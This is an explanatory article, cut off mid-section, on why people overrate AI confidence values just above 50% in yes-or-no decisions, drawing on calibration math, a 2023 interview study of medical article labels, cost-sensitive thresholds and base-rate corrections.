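# How people misread AI confidence values just above 50% in yes-or-no decisions

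## What a confidence value near 50% says in a yes-or-no decision

Many AI systems that answer yes-or-no questions show a confidence value next to the answer, a percentage that stands for the probability that the answer is correct. People use it to decide whether to accept the answer or check the case themselves. A coin toss would be right half the time, so a value of 51% or 52% gives the answer hardly any support.

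A search tool for medical literature might file an article under the topic "surgery" and show its confidence, 52%, inside a bar that runs from 0% to 100% and is coloured slightly past halfway. The screen then asks the reader to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the article is really about surgery. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2023) built a screen of this kind for a laboratory study, *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features*, and some of their participants apparently took values close to 50% for moderate support.

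### From a probability to an answer

The program behind such a screen is a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely a new case is to belong to a category. scikit-learn's *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a documentation page for a widely used programming library, divides classification into a statistical problem, like estimating the chance of rain tomorrow, and a decision problem, like choosing whether to take an umbrella. For the article on the screen, the statistical step estimates p, the probability that the article is about surgery. The decision step compares p with a threshold, the probability above which the system answers "yes". scikit-learn sets this threshold at 0.5 by default.

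Articles with p = 0.52 and p = 0.98 therefore both get the label "surgery". An article with p = 0.49 does not, although its score is almost the same as the one at 0.52. A confidence value is shown because the label alone doesn't indicate how far p is from 0.5.

The same rule keeps the confidence value from falling below 0.5. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" add up to 1, so the larger one is always at least 0.5. In scikit-learn's worked example, one case has the pair 0.94 and 0.06 and another has 0.0416 and 0.9583, and each time the classifier picks the answer with the larger number. The confidence in the chosen answer is therefore max(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of "yes". When there are two classes, charts of confidence values are empty to the left of 0.5, as described in *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023).

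The lowest confidence a system can show for its most likely answer depends on the number of possible answers. With k answers, the minimum is 1/k. If the system had to choose one topic out of ten, the minimum would be 10%, and a topic at 52% would be more likely than the other nine together. In a yes-or-no decision, the minimum is 50%, so 52% is almost the lowest value the system can show.

All of this holds for a threshold of 50%. Designers sometimes choose a different threshold, so a "yes" can come with a probability far below 50%. In an example on the scikit-learn page, the best threshold by an insurance company's measure of usefulness was around 0.02.

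### Two scales that share a midpoint

Psychologists who study how well people judge their own knowledge faced the same problem long before it arose in AI interfaces. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, use the question of whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. With what they call the half-range method, a person picks an answer and then states the probability that it is right, which must be at least 0.5. With the full-range method, the person states the probability of one answer fixed in advance, anywhere from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% sure that absinthe is a liqueur reports 0.8 on the half-range scale, but would report the same belief as 0.2 on the full-range scale if asked for the probability that it is a precious stone.

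AI interfaces use two scales for yes-or-no decisions. One shows the probability of "yes" and runs from 0% to 100%. The other shows confidence in the answer given and runs from 50% to 100%. An article with a 20% probability of being about surgery appears on the confidence scale as "not surgery, 80%". On both scales, 50% means that the system rates the two answers as equally likely. But 50% is the bottom of the confidence scale, whereas on the probability scale it is the midpoint between a firm "no" and a firm "yes".

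Experiments on AI advice have shown either confidence in the chosen answer, from 50% to 100%, or the probability of "yes", from 0% to 100%. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) used the first scale for a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of task and gave people a slider for their own answers. The midpoint divided "less" from "more", and confidence rose from 51% to 100% towards either end. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) used the second scale in a card game, where the AI gave its confidence, from 0 to 100, that a hidden card was red. *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021)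 also used the second scale, for film genres. It told participants that values close to 0% meant high confidence that the film did not belong to the genre, and that values close to 50% meant the system was unsure.

"Confidence" can refer to more than one scale. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls the field's terminology somewhat inconsistent and states that, by convention, confidence in a two-class problem means the probability of class 1, in effect "yes". Zhang and colleagues defined it as the probability of the most likely outcome. Some displays mix the two definitions. In the task in Li and Steyvers's *Learning to Trust* (2026), the AI named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence in that colour from 0% to 100%, so an answer could come with a value of 20%. Taken literally, that value means the other colour was more likely and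 the AI should have named it instead.

The surgery bar is also a mixture, though less obviously. Its scale starts at 0%, as if it showed the probability of "yes", but the tool shows the bar only next to topics it has already assigned. The value is therefore always above 50%, and the left half of the bar is always full. A bar at 52% looks about half full, even though 52% is close to the lowest value it can show.

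### Calibration, as a count

A confidence value is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. Values that do are called calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues define calibration over the long run, so that among all statements given a certain probability, the proportion that are true equals that probability. If the search tool is calibrated, then of 100 articles that it labels "surgery" at 52%, 52 are about surgery and 48 are not. The tool is therefore right about two more articles per hundred than a coin flip would be.

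No single article can confirm or refute the 52% figure, and even a long run of articles is weak evidence. In 100 answers, chance alone typically moves the number of correct ones up or down by about five, while 52% accuracy adds only two correct answers to the 50 expected from coin flips. It takes around 2,500 answers at 52% before the expected lead over coin flips is twice the usual chance variation. Someone who uses the tool a few times a day is therefore unlikely to learn from experience what 52% means, and has to work it out from the number itself.

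Confidence values can be calibrated for "yes" and "no" answers pooled together but not for each answer separately. Suppose a tool decides whether articles are about surgery and gives 100 "yes" answers and 100 "no" answers, all at 52% confidence. If 60 of the "yes" answers and 44 of the "no" answers are right, then 104 of the 200 are right, which is exactly 52%. Yet a reader who sees "surgery, 52%" is looking at an answer that is right 60 times in 100. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) states that, with two outcomes, calibration of the confidence in the chosen answer is a strictly weaker property than calibration of the probability of "yes". The stronger property rules out this example, and it covers both answers. If 52% of the articles given a 52% probability of "yes" are about surgery, the remaining 48% are not, which matches the probability the tool gave to "no". *Designing for Appropriate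 Reliance* (2024) contains a short proof of this.

Researchers can design an experiment so that the AI's confidence values are calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez filled their piles of 65 cards so that, across all piles with a given AI confidence, the share of red cards equalled that confidence. Calibration is less safe to assume outside the laboratory. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked language models to state their confidence in answers to test questions. When GPT-5.2 gave its most frequent value, 95, it was right 85% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it gave 100. Users may not notice such gaps. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, showed people confidence values that were on average ten points too high or too low. Without help, only 26% of those with the inflated values and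 29% of those with the deflated values recognised the problem. Neither result concerns near-50% values, meaning those just above 50% in a decision with two possible answers, because the language models answered mostly multiple-choice and mathematics questions and the people chose among three cities. Still, the results are a reason to consider whether a value is right separately from whether the reader understands it. The discussion from here on assumes that the value is right.

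### How far 52% is from a coin toss

Two standard conversions show how little 52% adds. Both set the coin toss at zero.

Log-odds measure evidence. The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the probability of the other answer, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). At 50%, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. At 52%, the odds are 0.52/0.48, or about 1.08, and the log-odds are 0.08. Independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so they add to the log-odds. The classifiers in Qu and colleagues' 2023 study were logistic regressions that added up a weight for each word in the article to get the log-odds of "yes". A total above 0 means a probability above 50%.

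If "yes" and "no" are equally common to begin with, the log-odds also measure how much evidence it takes to move from one confidence value to another. One clue with a weight of 0.08 moves a case from 50% to 52%. The classifier would need fourteen independent clues of that strength to reach 75%.

Rescaled confidence measures the advantage over a coin toss. It equals (p − 0.5)/0.5, where p is now the confidence in the answer given, so 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. This follows the usual method for comparing scales with different endpoints, which Dai and Wang also use: subtract the lowest possible value, then divide by the length of the scale. The result also equals p − (1 − p), the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. At 52%, that is 0.52 − 0.48, or 0.04. A system that could reliably answer 4 cases out of 100 and tossed a coin for the other 96 would do equally well.

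| Confidence value | Right and wrong in 100 answers | Log-odds | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 and 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 52% | 52 and 48 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 60 and 40 | 0.41 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 75 and 25 | 1.10 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 90 and 10 | 2.20 | 0.8 |

Near 50%, both measures are close to zero and differ only by a factor of about two. They diverge near certainty, where log-odds grow without limit and rescaled confidence stops at 1.

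Players in the card game won a point for a correct guess and lost one for a wrong guess, so the rescaled confidence in the last column is the average number of points per round for someone who always follows the AI. The value closest to 50% on the "red" side was 7/13, shown to players as 54. Following it earns about 0.08 points a round, while following the highest value, 12/13, earns about 0.85.

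Qu and colleagues used the rescaling formula for highlighting sentences but not for the bar. Their interface could highlight the sentences that had influenced the classifier, using stronger colour for higher rescaled confidence and counting anything below 50% as zero. In the 2021 version, the colour key labelled rescaled values up to 0.20 "not influential", which covers every sentence with a probability of up to 60%. A sentence at 52% therefore counted as not influential, while a film at 52% got a half-full bar.

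### The misreading

The table holds when "yes" and "no" cases are equally common and a wrong "yes" is as bad as a wrong "no". When "yes" cases are rare, or one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, 52% can deserve more weight.

Under these assumptions, people misread values just above 50% by treating the top rows of the table as if they were the middle ones. A person sees "surgery, 52%" and gives the answer roughly the weight that "surgery, 75%" would deserve. Someone who takes 52% to mean "a little over half of full confidence" has read it as a rescaled confidence of 0.52. A system with that rescaled confidence would be right 76 times in 100, but this one is right 52 times.

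A person with nothing else to go on can accept a "yes" at 52% without misreading the value, because "yes" is still a slightly better guess than "no". The mistake is to misjudge how much support the answer has, and people can make it even when the system is perfectly calibrated.

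## The study of medical article labels that reported the misreading

The report that people misread confidence values near 50% comes from interviews with 30 people on one American campus. Qu and colleagues, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, published the study in March 2023. They mainly wanted to know how two aids, a confidence bar and highlighted sentences, affect the way people check a label that software has given to an article. Misreading values like 52% was one of several difficulties people had with the aids.

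### The task

Each screen showed the title and abstract of a biomedical article, a medical subject such as COVID-19, and a topic within that subject, such as mortality. Experts had assigned the subject, which was always correct, but a classifier had assigned the topic, which could be wrong. Participants decided, "yes" or "no", whether the article was about the topic. The screen gave a short definition of the topic, and participants could look up unfamiliar terms on the web.

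Each participant judged 24 articles, 12 with the two aids and 12 without. Half the participants began with the aids and half without. In each set of 12, six labels were right and six were false positives, which assigned the article to a topic it did not belong to. Participants did not know about this split. With an even split, anyone who accepted every label, rejected every label or guessed would be right about half the time, so a higher score had to come from judging the articles.

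The articles covered 12 topics, each with its own classifier. Qu and colleagues trained every classifier on 150,000 articles that belonged to the topic and 150,000 that did not, then tested it on 200,000 randomly chosen articles. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of the topic's articles that the classifier finds. A score of 1 means both are perfect. Ten classifiers scored between 0.40 and 0.70, and the ones for "complications" and "mortality" scored about 0.30. Wrong labels were therefore a real problem with these classifiers, not just a result of how the researchers picked the articles.

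With the aids, the screen also showed the bar from 0% to 100%, with the exact value inside. Clicking on the topic turned on the sentence highlighting, and a "hide" button turned it off. Before this part of the session, participants watched a video about the aids and did a practice task. According to the video, values close to 100% meant the system was highly confident in the topic, and values close to 50% meant it was highly unsure. Any participant who later took 52% for moderate support had already heard the correct explanation.

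The participants were also better educated than most people who search for medical information. All had, or were working towards, a graduate degree in a field related to science or technology. Eighteen came from information and library science and eight from biomedical science. The participants' average age was 27.

### Slower and more confident, but not measurably more accurate

The aids made people slower and more confident, but Qu and colleagues found no significant improvement in their decisions.

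| Measure | Without the aids | With the aids | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.600 | 0.631 | No |
| Share of right labels that participants accepted | 0.683 | 0.717 | No |
| Share of accepted labels that were right | 0.597 | 0.639 | No |
| Agreement rate (share of all labels that participants accepted) | 0.583 | 0.586 | No |
| Seconds per article | 105 | 120 | Yes |
| Self-reported confidence, 1 to 7 | 3.70 | 5.17 | Yes |
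| How understandable the system's predictions were, 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 5.33 | Yes |
| Ease of use, 1 to 7 | 5.36 | 5.71 | Yes |

Each column covers 360 decisions, so an accuracy of 0.631 means that 227 were right, compared with 216 without the aids. If the decisions were independent, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13, so a lead of 11 is no evidence of a real improvement. The rates also imply that participants accepted 82 of the 180 wrong labels with the aids and 87 without. However, their confidence in their own decisions rose by about a point and a half on a seven-point scale.

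In both conditions, participants accepted more labels than they should have. Qu and colleagues suggest that people gave the system the benefit of the doubt because it is hard to find convincing evidence that an article is *not* about something. One participant felt confident rejecting the topic "surgery" for an article on COVID-19 only after learning that it was about teaching surgeons online during the pandemic.

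The number of labels people accepted is weak evidence against the misreading. If people took near-50% values for moderate support, we might expect the bar to make them accept more labels, but they accepted 211 with the aids and 210 without. However, the bar could have made people more willing to accept labels at 52% and less willing to accept labels at 65%, leaving the total about the same. Qu and colleagues analysed performance over whole sets of 12 articles, which hides any such pattern.

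Two participants judged each article, one with the aids and one without. Someone with the data could therefore select only the articles with confidence values near 50% and check whether participants who saw the bar accepted those labels more often than participants who did not. A difference could still be due to the highlighting rather than the bar.

### Reactions to low values in the interviews

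The misreading appears in the interviews that ended each session. For each aid, the researchers asked participants whether they had used it, what they hoped to get from it, how it had helped them decide and what difficulties they had. They also asked each participant to explain some of their decisions, right and wrong, without revealing the correct answers. All three authors analysed the answers of three participants and agreed on a set of themes. One author then coded all 30 interviews.

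Each count is the number of participants whose comments fitted a category. It does not measure how common a reaction was, because it leaves out participants who had the reaction but did not mention it.

Eighteen participants described using the confidence value to double-check a decision they had already made. A high value reassured those who had decided to accept a label. Three participants had decided to reject a label and then saw a value close to 50%, which did not necessarily reassure them. Qu and colleagues suggest that these participants may have misread 50% as "somewhat confident" when it meant "very unsure".

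Eight participants had trouble interpreting the confidence values. One could tell that a value over 95% was more persuasive than 60%, but did not know how much a difference of one percentage point mattered. Qu and colleagues infer that participants may have treated all extreme values alike while seeing large differences between values such as 60%, 65% and 70%. That would be backwards in log-odds, where going from 51% to 52% adds 0.04 and going from 95% to 96% adds 0.23. But the participant's remark is about the size of the steps between values and doesn't show that anyone read 50% as support, so these eight cannot simply be added to the three.

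A larger group of 18 participants struggled with borderline articles, which had a value close to 50% and few highlighted sentences. They complained that the system gave them almost no help. They were right about values like 52%, and someone who misread such a value as moderate support would have had less reason to complain.

Other comments also suggest that people understood low values as a sign of doubt. When the value was low, some participants spent longer on the article, and two avoided the highlighting because the system was uncertain. Qu and colleagues consider this counterproductive, since the highlighted sentences may still be the most relevant ones in the article. A sentence can contain strong evidence for a topic even if the rest of the article cancels it out. These two participants understood the confidence value correctly but were wrong about the highlighting.

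Two more participants did the opposite of the misreading and rejected labels simply because the values were close to 60%. Those labels turned out to be right. A calibrated value of 60% is weak support for "yes" and no reason by itself to answer "no", though in a sample where half the labels are wrong, a low value may be a better reason for doubt than it seems. The same bar therefore seems to have led some people to give a low value too much weight and others to count it against the label.

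### How well the interviews support the misreading

Qu and colleagues become more certain about the misreading as the paper goes on. In the results, they write that the three participants "may have" misinterpreted 50%. In the discussion, they state as a fact that some participants took it to mean "somewhat confident", though they present no further evidence in between. They also say in the results that they will return to the point when they discuss the challenges participants faced, but there they report only that eight participants had trouble with confidence values in general.

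The inference from the three participants is also weak, because someone who read the value correctly could have felt no reassurance at 52% either. Suppose a participant decides that an article is not about surgery and then sees "surgery, 52%". Read correctly, the value is hardly a reason to change the decision, but it doesn't confirm it and, if anything, is very slight evidence against it.

Someone who misread 52% as moderate support for the label should have become noticeably less sure about rejecting it, while someone who read the value correctly should have stayed about as sure as before. The paper does not report the participants' confidence before and after they saw the value, or any explanation from one of the three of what the number meant.

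None of the planned interview questions was about what 50% meant. In a later study with 15 participants, *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026), the interviewer asked people to explain in their own words what their estimated risk percentage meant. The study also recorded separately how well they thought they understood the display and how well they actually did. It was about disease risk, not confidence in a yes-or-no answer, but asking people to explain a bar at 52% in the same way would have provided much better evidence than a comment about reassurance.

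Asking people what they think AI confidence means matters because their ideas of it can differ. In interviews about chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), some people understood confidence as the probability that an answer was correct. Others thought it measured agreement among sources, or took it as evidence that the AI had already checked its answer. The interviews did not cover values near 50%, but someone who thinks confidence measures agreement among sources could read 52% as "about half the sources agree", which is a different mistake from misjudging a probability.

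The highlighting makes the interviews harder to interpret because every screen with the bar also offered highlighting. Participants could turn it off, and some preferred to read that way, but the study had no condition with the bar alone. Qu and colleagues rescaled the highlighting, but not the bar, so that 50% became zero. A half-full bar could therefore appear next to a text with hardly any colour. The bar would then suggest moderate support while the highlighting suggested little or none, because the video had told participants that sentences without highlighting contained no evidence.

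This mismatch makes the misreading more plausible, since a half-full bar looks like half of something. It also means that the study cannot show which aid caused a reaction. The 18 people who got almost no help from borderline articles may have been reacting more to the missing highlights than to the number. The medical study had only two versions of the interface, while an earlier film study by Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) had four and compared how much each aid contributed.

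Memory may also have affected the participants' explanations, because the interviews came at the end of the session. The 15 participants who started with the aids then judged 12 articles without them, which took about 21 minutes at the average speed, before anyone asked about the bar. Seeing some of their articles again would have helped them remember, but they may have reconstructed some of their reasons afterwards.

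The misreading may still have happened. The researchers heard the full interviews and may have had better grounds for their interpretation than the few lines they printed. A count of three out of 30 also doesn't mean that the misreading is rare. With the aids, participants rejected about five of their 12 labels on average, and only some of those would have had values close to 50%. The paper doesn't report how many, so three people could be a large share of those who could have had this reaction.

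The video may also have kept the number down. People who use a search tool at home rarely watch an explanation of its confidence values first, so more of them might misread a half-full bar. We can't check this from the study because it had no group without the explanation.

### Later work

As of December 2026, a search mainly of preprints had found no direct test of the misreading and no replication of the study. In a simple test, researchers could show people the bar alone, at values from 51% to 99%, and ask how many out of 100 such labels they would expect to be right.

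Qu, Arguello and Wang later studied how to explain why a classifier associates a word like "problems" with positive product reviews. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested several kinds of explanation with 300 new participants, and cites their medical study for the participants who ignored highlighted sentences they could not make sense of. One of the explanations was a pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative. A 52% share would look like an almost even split in such a chart, but the researchers chose words that were strongly associated with one side, so they did not test how people read a nearly even split. Qu's doctoral dissertation, supervised by Wang and defended in 2025, was also about puzzling explanations of this kind.

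People may misread confidence values by applying their own cut-offs. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), people answered questions with the help of a model that showed its confidence, and some described cut-offs they had made up. One became very sceptical below 50%, another began to think the question through below 45%, and a third was comfortable with anything above 40%. The model's confidence could fall below 50%, so these rules singled out some answers for doubt. On the medical screen, the same rules would have led people to accept every label, because the bar never showed less than 50%. It is not known whether anyone in the medical study used such a rule.

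Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, studied a decision that did have only two answers, whether a written statement was truthful or deceptive. They showed 373 people an AI's judgments on a scale from −50 (deceptive) to 50 (truthful), so an undecided judgment was close to 0. People departed from the AI's judgment more often when it was more confident, especially when it called a statement deceptive. We can learn little about the misreading from this experiment, though, because an undecided judgment appeared as a number like 2, which nobody is likely to mistake for "a little over half".

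The closest later measurement comes from Li and Steyvers, who estimated how accurate people expect an AI to be when it reports 50% confidence. Their experiment was not a replication, because it used coloured dots instead of medical articles and showed confidence as a number instead of a half-full bar. But it gave a numerical estimate of the belief, for which the 2023 interviews had provided only hints.

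## When a moderate reading of 50% is right and when it is too generous

The right reading of a value near 50% depends on where the value comes from and what the person wants to know. Qu and colleagues treat "very unsure" as the right reading and "somewhat confident" as the wrong one. But moderate support can fairly describe the evidence behind a 52% answer, and acting on such an answer can be sensible. On some displays, though, even "very unsure" is too generous a reading.

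### Strong evidence for an uncertain answer

Philosophers distinguish how probable a conclusion is from how much the evidence has raised its probability. Crupi's entry on confirmation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first "firmness", a term from Rudolf Carnap, and the second "relevance". For example, after a positive test for a very rare disease, the disease may still be improbable even though the test has made it much more probable.

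In log-odds, the change from the base rate to the final value measures the evidence. The base rate is the share of "yes" cases before anyone looks at the case at hand. The final value measures the conclusion, and it equals the change only when the base rate is 50%.

Suppose 1% of patients have a condition, and a calibrated system gives one patient a 52% probability of having it. The patient's data raised the odds from 1/99, or 0.0101, to 0.52/0.48, or 1.083, which is an increase by a factor of about 107. This factor is the likelihood ratio, which means that findings like this patient's are about 107 times as common among people with the condition as among people without it. In a group of 10,000 people, 100 have the condition. If 78 of them and 72 of the other 9,900 have the findings, then 78 of the 150 people with the findings have the condition, which is 52%.

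A forensic scientist could call evidence of this strength moderate. SWGDAM (2025), a North American working group on DNA analysis, recommends the words "limited support" for likelihood ratios from 2 to just under 100 and "moderate support" from 100 to just under 10,000. But at a base rate of 50%, a 52% answer has a likelihood ratio of only 1.08, too low even for "limited support".

A forensic scale rates the strength of findings, and under guidance on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, experts should not give an opinion on the competing propositions. A confidence value is the probability that a proposition is true. A doctor who sees a calibrated 52% may find the evidence strong but should still expect 48 out of 100 such patients not to have the condition. The doctor also shouldn't lower the value because the condition is rare, since a calibrated value already includes the base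 rate. If the base rate were about 1%, applying it again would turn 52% into about 1%.

Evidence can favour an answer even when the answer's probability is exactly 50%. In an example from Mangiarulo, Pighin and colleagues (2021), a third of the figures in a set are black and the rest are white, but half of the circles are black. Learning that a figure is a circle doubles the odds that it is black, although black and white are then equally likely. Pighin, Tentori and Mangiarulo (2022), in *The effect of evidential impact on perceptual probabilistic judgments*, gave people tasks of this kind and found systematic distortions in their probability judgments.

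People may be better at judging how strongly evidence supports a conclusion than how probable the conclusion is. Tentori, Chater and Crupi (2016) compared the two kinds of judgment on the same materials and found that judgments of the evidence's impact were more accurate and more consistent over time. Those judgments also predicted the direction of people's errors about probability. None of this research tested AI confidence values, but it suggests that someone who calls 52% moderate support for a rare condition could be right about the strength of the evidence and still misjudge how likely the condition is.

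### When one mistake is worse than the other

A person can also act on a 52% answer without misjudging it. As Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out, it can be best to act as if one answer is true even when the other is more probable. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting on a "yes" is worthwhile when its probability is above

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

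Doctors can work out how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm by asking how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer. In an example from *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016), a urologist would do no more than ten to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This means accepting nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so a miss counts as nine times as harmful as a false alarm. The threshold for doing a biopsy is therefore 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If an unnecessary biopsy counts as 1 unit of harm, then at 52% the expected harm is 4.68 (0.52 × 9) from skipping the biopsy and 0.48 from doing it, so the biopsy is clearly the better choice even though the diagnosis is almost a coin toss.

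The threshold can be lower still. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a fraudulent transaction gains the bank $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20. Approving a fraudulent transaction loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount. For a $1,000 purchase, refusing is therefore $1,020 better than approving if the purchase is fraudulent and $40 worse if it is legitimate. The bank should refuse once the probability of fraud is above 40/(40 + 1,020), or about 4%.

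If instead a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 90%, and 52% is far too low to act on. The participants in the medical article study received a flat $30, so neither error was worse for them than the other. But a researcher who must not miss any article on surgery could sensibly keep everything labelled at 52%, knowing that almost half of it will be irrelevant.

### When there are many possible answers

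The number of possible answers also matters. If a system has to identify an object as one of 1,000 equally common kinds, a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time. An answer at 52% is 520 times as likely to be right as that guess.

With 1,000 possible answers, the lowest possible value is 0.1%, so a confidence of 52% rescales to (0.52 − 0.001)/(1 − 0.001), or about 0.52. Someone who reads it as "a little over half of full confidence" is almost exactly right. The rescaled confidence drops to 0.47 with ten possible answers, 0.36 with four and 0.04 with two.

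The distribution of the other 48% also matters. If the remaining 999 answers share it equally, each has a probability of about 0.05%, and the top answer is far more likely than any other. But if one other answer has 47%, choosing between the two is almost a coin toss again.

### Scores from balanced training data

The discussion so far has assumed that the 52% is calibrated. It may not be if the classifier learned from equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases but is now used where "yes" is rare. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) write in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that developers intentionally train many medical scores on data that is more balanced than the cases the scores are later used on. Without a correction, a score that fits a population with half "yes" cases is too high for one with few.

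Elkan gives a correction, which is simplest in terms of odds. If p is the score from balanced training and b is the base rate in use, the corrected probability p′ satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × b/(1 − b).

A score of 52% has odds of 1.083. A base rate of 5% has odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.057, which is a probability of 0.057/1.057, or 5.4%. A label shown at 52% would therefore be right about five times in 100, close to the base rate, because the score provides almost no evidence either way.

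| Score after balanced training | Corrected, base rate 20% | Corrected, base rate 5% | Corrected, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 21% | 5% | 1% |
| 75% | 43% | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 69% | 32% | 8% |
| 95% | 83% | 50% | 16% |
| 98% | 92% | 72% | 33% |

With balanced training data and a base rate of 5%, the score has to reach 95% before "yes" is as likely as "no". If the training data had some other mix, the correction also divides the odds by the base-rate odds in those data. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) notes that the correction shifts every score by the same amount in log-odds. In the balanced example, the shift is −2.94.

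Experiments have found errors of about this size. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, trained logistic regressions, the type of classifier in the medical article study, on artificially balanced data. In simulations, the scores were typically too high by at least 4.5 in log-odds when 1% of real cases were "yes" (the formula predicts 4.6), at least 2.1 when 10% were (predicted 2.2) and at least 0.7 when 30% were (predicted 0.85). In real data on ovarian tumours, about 20% of which were malignant, the scores were too high by 1.3 to 1.5 (predicted 1.4). A score of 52% from such a model would mean a probability of roughly 20%.

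The formula assumes that the scores were right for the balanced data and that only the base rate has changed. The "yes" and "no" cases in use must each resemble those in training, which they may not if developers balanced the data with synthetic cases. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which tested models built from many decision trees, the formula did not reduce the average gap between the scores and the actual frequencies (0.090 before, 0.096 after), but recalibrating on separate real data cut it to 0.026. *Reliability Assessment Framework Based on Feature Separability for Pathological Cell Image Classification* (2025) also cites evidence that the benefit of the correction depends on the model and the data.

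Qu and colleagues trained their classifiers on balanced sets of real articles, so their scores may have been too high for everyday use. They did not report how common each topic was, so the 5% base rate is only an illustration. The classifiers' low F1 scores on randomly chosen articles are consistent with the topics being rare. A classifier that finds 85% of "yes" cases and wrongly labels 15% of "no" cases has an F1 of 0.85 on balanced data, but only 0.36 at a base rate of 5%. A weak classifier can also score poorly on a common topic, however, so the F1 scores are not enough to determine the base rates.

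### What a low value meant in the medical article study

The researchers made sure that exactly half of the labels in the study were wrong, so the labels were not a sample of everyday use. This also means that if labels with higher values were right at least as often as those with lower values, the labels with the lowest values were right at most half the time. Qu and colleagues do not report this consequence.

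A confidence value near 50% was a reason to disagree with the label, unless the values were no guide at all to which labels were right. Across all the values shown, half the labels had to be right. If labels with the lowest values had been right more than half the time, labels with higher values would have been too, and the overall share would have been above 50%. Suppose, for example, that the 360 labels fell into three equal groups by confidence value. If 90 labels in the top group and 54 in the middle group were right, only 36 of the 120 in the bottom group, or 30%, could be right.

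The same conclusion holds if the topics were rare, even though showing equal numbers of right and wrong labels then made right ones more common than in everyday use. At a base rate of 5%, the classifier with an F1 of 0.36 would assign about 4.25 right labels and 14.25 wrong ones per 100 articles. Showing equal numbers of each multiplies the odds that a label is right by 14.25/4.25, or 3.35. For a label at 52%, this raises the odds from 0.057 to 0.19, a probability of only 16%.

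The argument depends on labels with higher confidence values being right at least as often as labels with lower ones, which is plausible, but the paper does not confirm it. The labels came from 12 classifiers of differing quality, so a 60% label for one topic may have been more likely to be right than a 70% label for another. The researchers could check this by counting how many labels near 50% were right.

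This makes the two participants who rejected correct labels because the values were close to 60% seem more reasonable. Qu and colleagues count blindly rejecting low-confidence labels as relying too heavily on the display. But rejecting all the labels with the lowest values in this sample would probably have been right at least half the time, although participants could not have known that.

People can sometimes learn from experience that low confidence values are a warning. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues, 2025), people checked whether a classifier had correctly labelled pictures as cats or dogs. A green border marked confidence of 80% or more, and a yellow border marked anything lower. One participant estimated that the green answers were right about 95% of the time and the yellow ones wrong 95% of the time. If that estimate was accurate,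 the best response to a yellow border was to choose the other animal. However, this is one person's impression, and the yellow range went far above 50%.

### When the moderate reading is an error

People are wrong to read a confidence value near 50% as moderate support when there are two possible answers, the value is calibrated for the cases they see, and they are judging how likely the answer is to be right. The error is larger if balanced training or the way someone selected the cases makes the value too high for them. If the value is too low, the moderate reading may be correct. For example, someone who has checked many answers shown at 52% and found three-quarters of them right has good reason to trust the next one.

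In the medical article study, participants were probably wrong to read the score as moderate, even if they meant the strength of the evidence rather than the chance that the answer was right. With balanced training data, a score of 52% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.08, so the classifier had found almost no evidence for the label.

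## The 2026 experiment in which 50% was read as about 65%

Li and Steyvers estimate that people with no experience of an AI expect it to be right about 65% of the time when it shows 50% confidence. Their AI chose between two colours, so the result concerns near-50% values in two-way decisions. But they inferred the 65% using a mathematical model of people's judgements, rather than by asking people what 50% meant.

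### Judging an AI from its confidence alone

Each of the 200 participants completed 50 trials. On each trial, the AI named the colour it estimated had more dots and showed its confidence in that answer, from 0% to 100%. Participants could not work out the colour themselves, so they judged whether the AI was right from the confidence value alone. They then found out whether it was right.

The experiment used four versions of the AI. The standard version's confidence had no built-in bias. The overconfident version's accuracy was lower than its confidence values, and the underconfident version's accuracy was higher. The reversed version was less accurate when its confidence was higher.

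The design separates how people read a number from most other things that affect whether they accept an AI's answer. Unlike in the medical article study, participants had no text to read, no highlighting, and no opinion of their own to defend.

### A straight line in log-odds

The model converts the displayed confidence into log-odds, where 50% is 0, and assumes that the accuracy people expect lies on a straight line:

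perceived accuracy in log-odds = b + w × (displayed confidence in log-odds)

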